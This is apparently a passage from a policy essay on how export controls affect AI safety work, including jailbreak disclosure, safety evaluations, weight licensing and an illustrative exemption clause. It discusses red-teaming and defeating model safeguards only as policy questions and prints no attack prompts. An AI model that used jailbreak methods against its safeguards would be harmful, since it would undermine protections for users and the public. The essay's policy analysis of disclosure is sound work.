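Researchers commonly wait for a repair before publishing a flaw in ordinary software. This works less well when no complete repair exists, because they may wait forever. OpenAI's disclosure policy described some problems with its models as ones that "cannot be fixed directly", and Google said much the same about jailbreaks. One could conclude that the most dangerous methods should stay private permanently, or that waiting gains too little to justify withholding methods from everyone else. Permanent secrecy seems right for a prompt that reliably produces help with a weapon, but it is hard to defend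 for a method that makes a chatbot swear.

Opponents of secrecy reply that developers do not fix flaws they are not told about. Taken literally, this argument supports only private reports to the developer. Publication matters more when private reporting fails. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that warned several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time. The student in Boston could have the same trouble if the company's policy excludes jailbreaks.

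Models from different developers can share a weakness, so a private report to one company may leave the others exposed, even if that company responds well. Some researchers have therefore called for a system that passes reports to everyone affected, which could provide some of the benefits of publication without informing abusers.

Piao and colleagues found that companies generally began to mention particular AI flaws in their policies after academics had published on them and real incidents had occurred. Companies may have been responding to the publications, but millions of people also started using chatbots during those years, which would have pushed companies to update their policies anyway.

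Many researchers already publish only part of what they find. The studies the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed used warnings, shortened the harmful outputs, printed a few examples or omitted the outputs entirely. A paper can report how often a method succeeded, and against which models, without giving readers a prompt they can copy. Withholding the prompt makes the result harder for other scientists to check. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among testers on when to notify a company or how much to release, so each researcher has to guess.

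Requiring permission before publication would be a much bigger step for a government. The American encryption cases centered on source code, but a red-teaming method is often a few paragraphs of English, so it is more like the academic paper that the State Department eventually let Daniel Bernstein publish.

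## How should new rules be drafted so that safety work can continue?

Existing export rules may already slow some AI safety tests. Before releasing a model, large developers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the experts who can judge its answers are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that unpublished information on how to produce Nipah virus or the toxin ricin can be controlled technology, even if it comes from a model. An American tester who shows such an answer to a foreign colleague in the United States may be making a deemed export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says that debates about chips and weights have obscured the consequential problem of how to treat models' answers.

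The usual exclusions don't help much here, because companies keep their test results confidential rather than publishing them, and a model trained only on public material can still combine it into something new. Getting permission can take a month or more, but companies often have only weeks for testing. Under the EAR, some biological technology can be shared without a licence with members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western participants that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The separate arms rules, which cover subjects such as weaponised anthrax, require permission to share technical data with almost any foreign colleague, including a British or Canadian one.

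In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House about these "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company dropped because of the current ones. They also point out that export law gives developers a reason to test, because a released model that gave controlled information to foreigners could put its developer in breach. They want BIS to issue guidance and create a narrow licence exception.

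### Deciding what to control

A threshold determines which models a rule covers. The 2025 rule on weights based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy for a developer to work out but a poor guide to danger. A threshold based on capability would be closer to what governments fear, such as a model that can break into computers without human help. But someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, and some of the best testers are abroad. A careless rule could require developers to get a licence before sharing a model with those testers, even though the test is needed to determine whether the model requires a licence. Governments could avoid this by letting developers share an untested model with qualified evaluators without a licence until the results are in.

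After the June 2026 order, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to publish a threshold. Other developers would then know which abilities worry the government.

End-use bans target what people do with a technology. In 2021 BIS extended one to cover Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, according to the Federal Register. A similar ban for AI could forbid companies to help a hostile spy agency use testing tools, while still letting the tools circulate freely.

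The ban fails if the seller avoids learning what the customer does. Loose wording can also cover people who test models for safety. American rules forbid services that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, and Bloomfield and colleagues worry that a researcher who gets a model to describe such a weapon might fear prosecution. They think this should not count as assistance, but BIS had given no explicit guidance when they wrote.

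### Deciding what to leave out

The exclusion for published material, which eventually freed most encryption source code, is the simplest protection for people who study open models, because nobody has to prove who they are or explain why they want the weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that several analysts call this exclusion a loophole in the 2025 rule, since much of a model's ability spreads when people adapt it after release. But it also accepts that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication. Licensing open models would require developers to check who was downloading them, which an essay in Just Security describes as "destroying the core of open access".

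The exclusion does nothing, however, for work that has to stay confidential.

An exclusion for defined safety activities, like the one the Wassenaar members adopted for software flaws in 2017, would fill that gap. For AI, it could protect private reports of jailbreaks and the exchange of test results. The exclusion would work badly if it listed approved products instead of activities. Bratus and colleagues warned in 2014 that a short list of exempt tools could not prevent unintended harm, because modern security software combines so many techniques.

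Bratus and colleagues also argued that defenders need to exchange both individual findings and the tools that automate the search for flaws. If an AI rule exempted only know-how and technical data, as the 2017 exclusion does, a tester could explain a jailbreak to a foreign developer but might need a licence to send the program that generates a thousand variations of it.

### Deciding whom to trust

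License Exception ACE depends partly on who the recipient is. A similar exception for AI could let approved evaluators receive closed weights without waiting for a licence. For biological testing, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the exception to foreigners from low-risk countries, and requiring organisations to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept periodic audits.

How well an exception for low-risk countries protects safety work depends largely on which countries officials include. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a recent paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses AI could exploit in the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and helped to fix them. The researchers worked in the United States, Britain and Switzerland. An exception based on the 2025 list for closed weights, which left out Switzerland, would have excluded some of them.

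For a developer's own foreign engineers, the 2024 general licence for quantum research is a better template. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text, it covers new hires and non-permanent employees, whereas the 2025 rule on weights exempted only permanent regular staff. Employers must still check people against the government's restricted-party lists and keep records. If the June 2026 order had included such a licence, Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept working on Fable 5. The licence would not have helped the public, because Anthropic did not know its users well enough to report on them.

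A government will probably need several of these provisions. Flaw reports and most test results need an exclusion, because they have to be shared quickly and often come from people without lawyers. Closed weights justify more checking, so a threshold with an exception for evaluators suits them better.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any law or bill. It adapts the 2017 definitions and assumes that a government has already put some AI software and technology on its control list.

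> **Illustration**
>
> The controls on AI software and technology do not apply to prompts, test results, explanations or testing software that a person shares for (a) *model-flaw disclosure*, meaning reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, so that it can be fixed; (b) *safety evaluation*, meaning testing a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, with its developer or others carrying out the test, to reduce the risk; or (c) *incident response*, meaning exchanging the information needed to contain or repair harm involving a model, with those responsible for doing so. A "flaw" includes any way of making a model do what its safeguards should prevent, even if nobody gains unauthorised access to a computer or data. This exclusion does not cover the weights of a controlled model or a modified copy of them, or sharing by anyone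 who knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the material to attack people or systems without permission. Controls on weapons technology and on named recipients still apply.

The definition of a flaw is broad because many companies do not treat jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. The clause covers testing software, and nobody has to publish anything or file a form to rely on it. It would not exempt a model's unpublished instructions for making ricin, so people who test models for biological risks would still need the separate exception that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

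### Four cases

The clause does not cover model weights. If a government brought back a control on them, Britain's AI Security Institute would need an exception for evaluators before it could receive closed weights from an American developer. That exception should depend on the purpose of the transfer, which was not a condition of the 2025 exception.

The clause would cover much of what the developer and the institute exchange during the test, including prompts and findings. Recordings of the model's internal activity would probably count as test results, but the drafters would need to limit large recordings if they could be used to reconstruct the weights. A natural language autoencoder would fall outside the clause because it is a modified copy of the model, but an activation oracle might qualify.

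The doctoral student from India has fewer problems if she studies an open-weight model at her American university. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that even the 2025 rule did not control freely available weights, and the exclusion for fundamental research should cover her results if she plans to publish them freely. She doesn't need the illustrative clause, but she does need any future rule to keep the exclusion for published weights and to say that a small change to an open model does not bring her private version under control. The older rules on weapons could still apply if her supervisor showed her the model's unpublished answers about a dangerous pathogen.

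The third case is a report to a developer abroad. The student in Boston finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a French company's chatbot, and emails the company the prompt, an explanation and a short program that repeats the attack. All three items fall under model-flaw disclosure, even if the company's own policy excludes jailbreak reports. If the chatbot's answer contains unpublished instructions for a weapon, she should send the prompt without the answer. The company can reproduce the answer itself, and she avoids exporting weapons technology.

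Finally, an American firm might offer a foreign intelligence service a program that uses an AI model to break into networks, and call it a safety evaluation tool. The clause does not apply if the firm has reason to know that the service will attack other people's systems. If the customer is a military intelligence service in China or Russia, the end-use controls could also require a licence for the firm's help.

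A sale to a friendly country's intelligence service is harder to judge, because the firm may say the service only wants to test its own networks. Excluding every intelligence service from the clause would be simple, but it would block useful reports, such as those to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations fix flaws and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The government could instead require the firm to get a written statement of which systems the customer will test, so that the firm can't later claim it never asked, although the customer could still lie.

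### Why weights need stricter treatment than flaw reports

Nobody can recall weights after someone has copied them, even if the researcher who held them meant well. A thief who stole them from a careless university could use the model for anything. This is a good reason to leave weights out of a broad exclusion for safety work.

A flaw report carries less risk than model weights. It goes to people who already control the model, so it lets them fix the flaw without giving them a new ability. It also covers only one weakness, and a stolen report is much less useful once the developer blocks the attack. Stolen weights give a thief everything the model can do, and the developer cannot repair the stolen copy.

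The contrast is weaker for open models, because a jailbreak may keep working on copies that people have already downloaded. But an open model's safeguards are often easy to remove, as Hedlin points out, so a leaked report adds little to what an abuser could already do.

Governments can exempt flaw reports from the controls without exempting model weights. They can also encourage developers to let outsiders study a model in depth on the developer's servers, which would make many transfers of weights unnecessary.

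### Pretexts and small researchers

Someone who wants attack tools could pose as a safety researcher. The danger is greater when the developer shares information with the researcher. A fake evaluator may receive unpublished attack methods, whereas a fake tester who reports a flaw to the developer learns little in return.

In the illustrative clause, the words "others carrying out the test" are therefore the easiest to abuse. A government could narrow them to evaluators chosen by the developer or a public body. The clause would then not cover two independent researchers who want to compare jailbreaks, and the 2017 exclusion doesn't cover them either. The broader wording seems worth the risk for most chatbots, but the government might reasonably insist on the narrower wording for a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.

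Vetting creates a different problem, because large institutions can pass it much more easily. Bratus and colleagues made a similar complaint about the intrusion-software control, arguing that slowing software engineering protects established companies from smaller rivals and would ultimately harm the outsiders who build protections for dissidents.

The best way to help researchers with few resources is to require no vetting where a mistake would do limited damage. Where vetting is necessary, the government could publish the criteria and let universities vouch for outsiders. It could also pay for shared, secure computing centres, so that a professor in Zurich would not have to build one to receive closed weights. Many self-taught researchers would still not get closed weights, which most developers don't offer them today either. The exclusion for open models will therefore probably matter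 more to them than any exception.

### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right "chokepoints", stages that a technology has to pass through and that a government can control. Khawam is also one of the lawyers who proposed the exception for biological testing, so he evidently sees no conflict between effective controls and allowing safety work.

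His argument suggests that a rule on weights would achieve the most if it applied before a model is published. Requiring a licence to share an already published model would burden researchers and stop almost nobody else.

Others doubt that export controls are the right tool. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), from the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that governments should abandon controls that miss their aims and have serious drawbacks. It also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. That is a good argument where models are hosted, but no provider can monitor copies that have been stolen or downloaded.

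The events of June 2026 also showed how easily customers can turn to other suppliers. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have started building the model before the order. But the order applied to one American company, and foreign customers could immediately download a competitor's product. Such a control adds little security if the competing product is nearly as good, though it may gain useful time if the restricted model is much more dangerous than anything else available.

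### Speech safeguards for weight licensing

A licensing rule for weights would also revive the free-speech questions that the encryption cases left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Based on the withdrawn ruling in Bernstein's case, these protections could include a clear standard for refusals, a firm deadline and quick access to a court.

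The encryption cases give only partial support to the reply that weights do not need this protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, and that a law may restrict their transfer because of what they do. It says that courts have repeatedly upheld similar restrictions even on source code, which is far more expressive. The judge in Karn's case accepted a restriction based on what code does, but the Sixth Circuit in Junger's case said the government had to show that the harm was real.

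Another essay in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite view. It argues, while accepting that the point is contestable, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply. The claim looks stronger for publishing a model than for sending it privately to a customer. This is another reason to keep the exclusion for published material, which an essay in the Harvard Law Review describes as a way of writing First Amendment values into export law.

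Researchers and developers cannot safely leave these questions to the courts. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks several Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. But Cremean (2026), writing in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports. A developer who publishes a model might therefore have a good case, while one who is refused permission for a private transfer to a foreign safety tester might have almost no case. If Congress wants the second developer to have a fair hearing, the statute should require one.

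Safeguards carry risks. A short deadline could force officials to decide before they understand a new model, and a court case could expose secret evidence. But officials can ask for a brief extension if they explain why, and judges can examine secret evidence in private. The clear standards and quick decisions in Vagle's proposal would help researchers even if the Supreme Court held that weights are not speech.

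### Making and reviewing the rules

Expert consultation has the best record of any procedural safeguard in these disputes. In 2015, public comments stopped a bad rule before it took effect, and two security specialists later helped rewrite the international text. For AI, officials should consult people who test models in universities and small groups, as well as large developers, which will respond without being asked. If the danger is too urgent for public comments, officials can still consult a few outside experts before acting and invite wider comment afterwards.

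The government should also publish its reasons, including which capability it is concerned about and the evidence that a restriction would help. It can leave out details that would assist an attacker. Researchers cannot follow or challenge a rule without knowing what it covers. Conner raised this problem about the Trump administration's unpublished AI framework.

Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times for licence applications that involve safety testing. Such guarantees would be hard to meet at the moment. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that BIS became slower at processing applications in 2025 and the first half of 2026, amid high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. If Congress sets a deadline without paying for more staff, officials may refuse difficult applications on the last day.

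The rule also has to specify what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval might be reasonable for testing software but would be reckless for the weights of a dangerous model. An overdue application for such weights could instead go to a named senior official, who would have to decide within a few days. A refused applicant should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision, and then to a court. If the application is for a safety test, the appeal has to finish before the developer releases the model.

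Review dates would help with rules that outlive their purpose. If the unenforced 2025 entry for model weights had carried an expiry date, officials would have had to justify keeping it or let it lapse.

The effect of an expiry date depends on whether it applies to the restriction or to the permission. BIS's General Order No. 7, for example, contained a temporary licence for some dealings with foreign companies linked to listed ones, due to expire on 1 December 2025. Exporters lose a permission like that on its expiry date unless officials act. If a restriction on AI models expired instead, researchers would regain their freedom unless officials could justify renewing the restriction.
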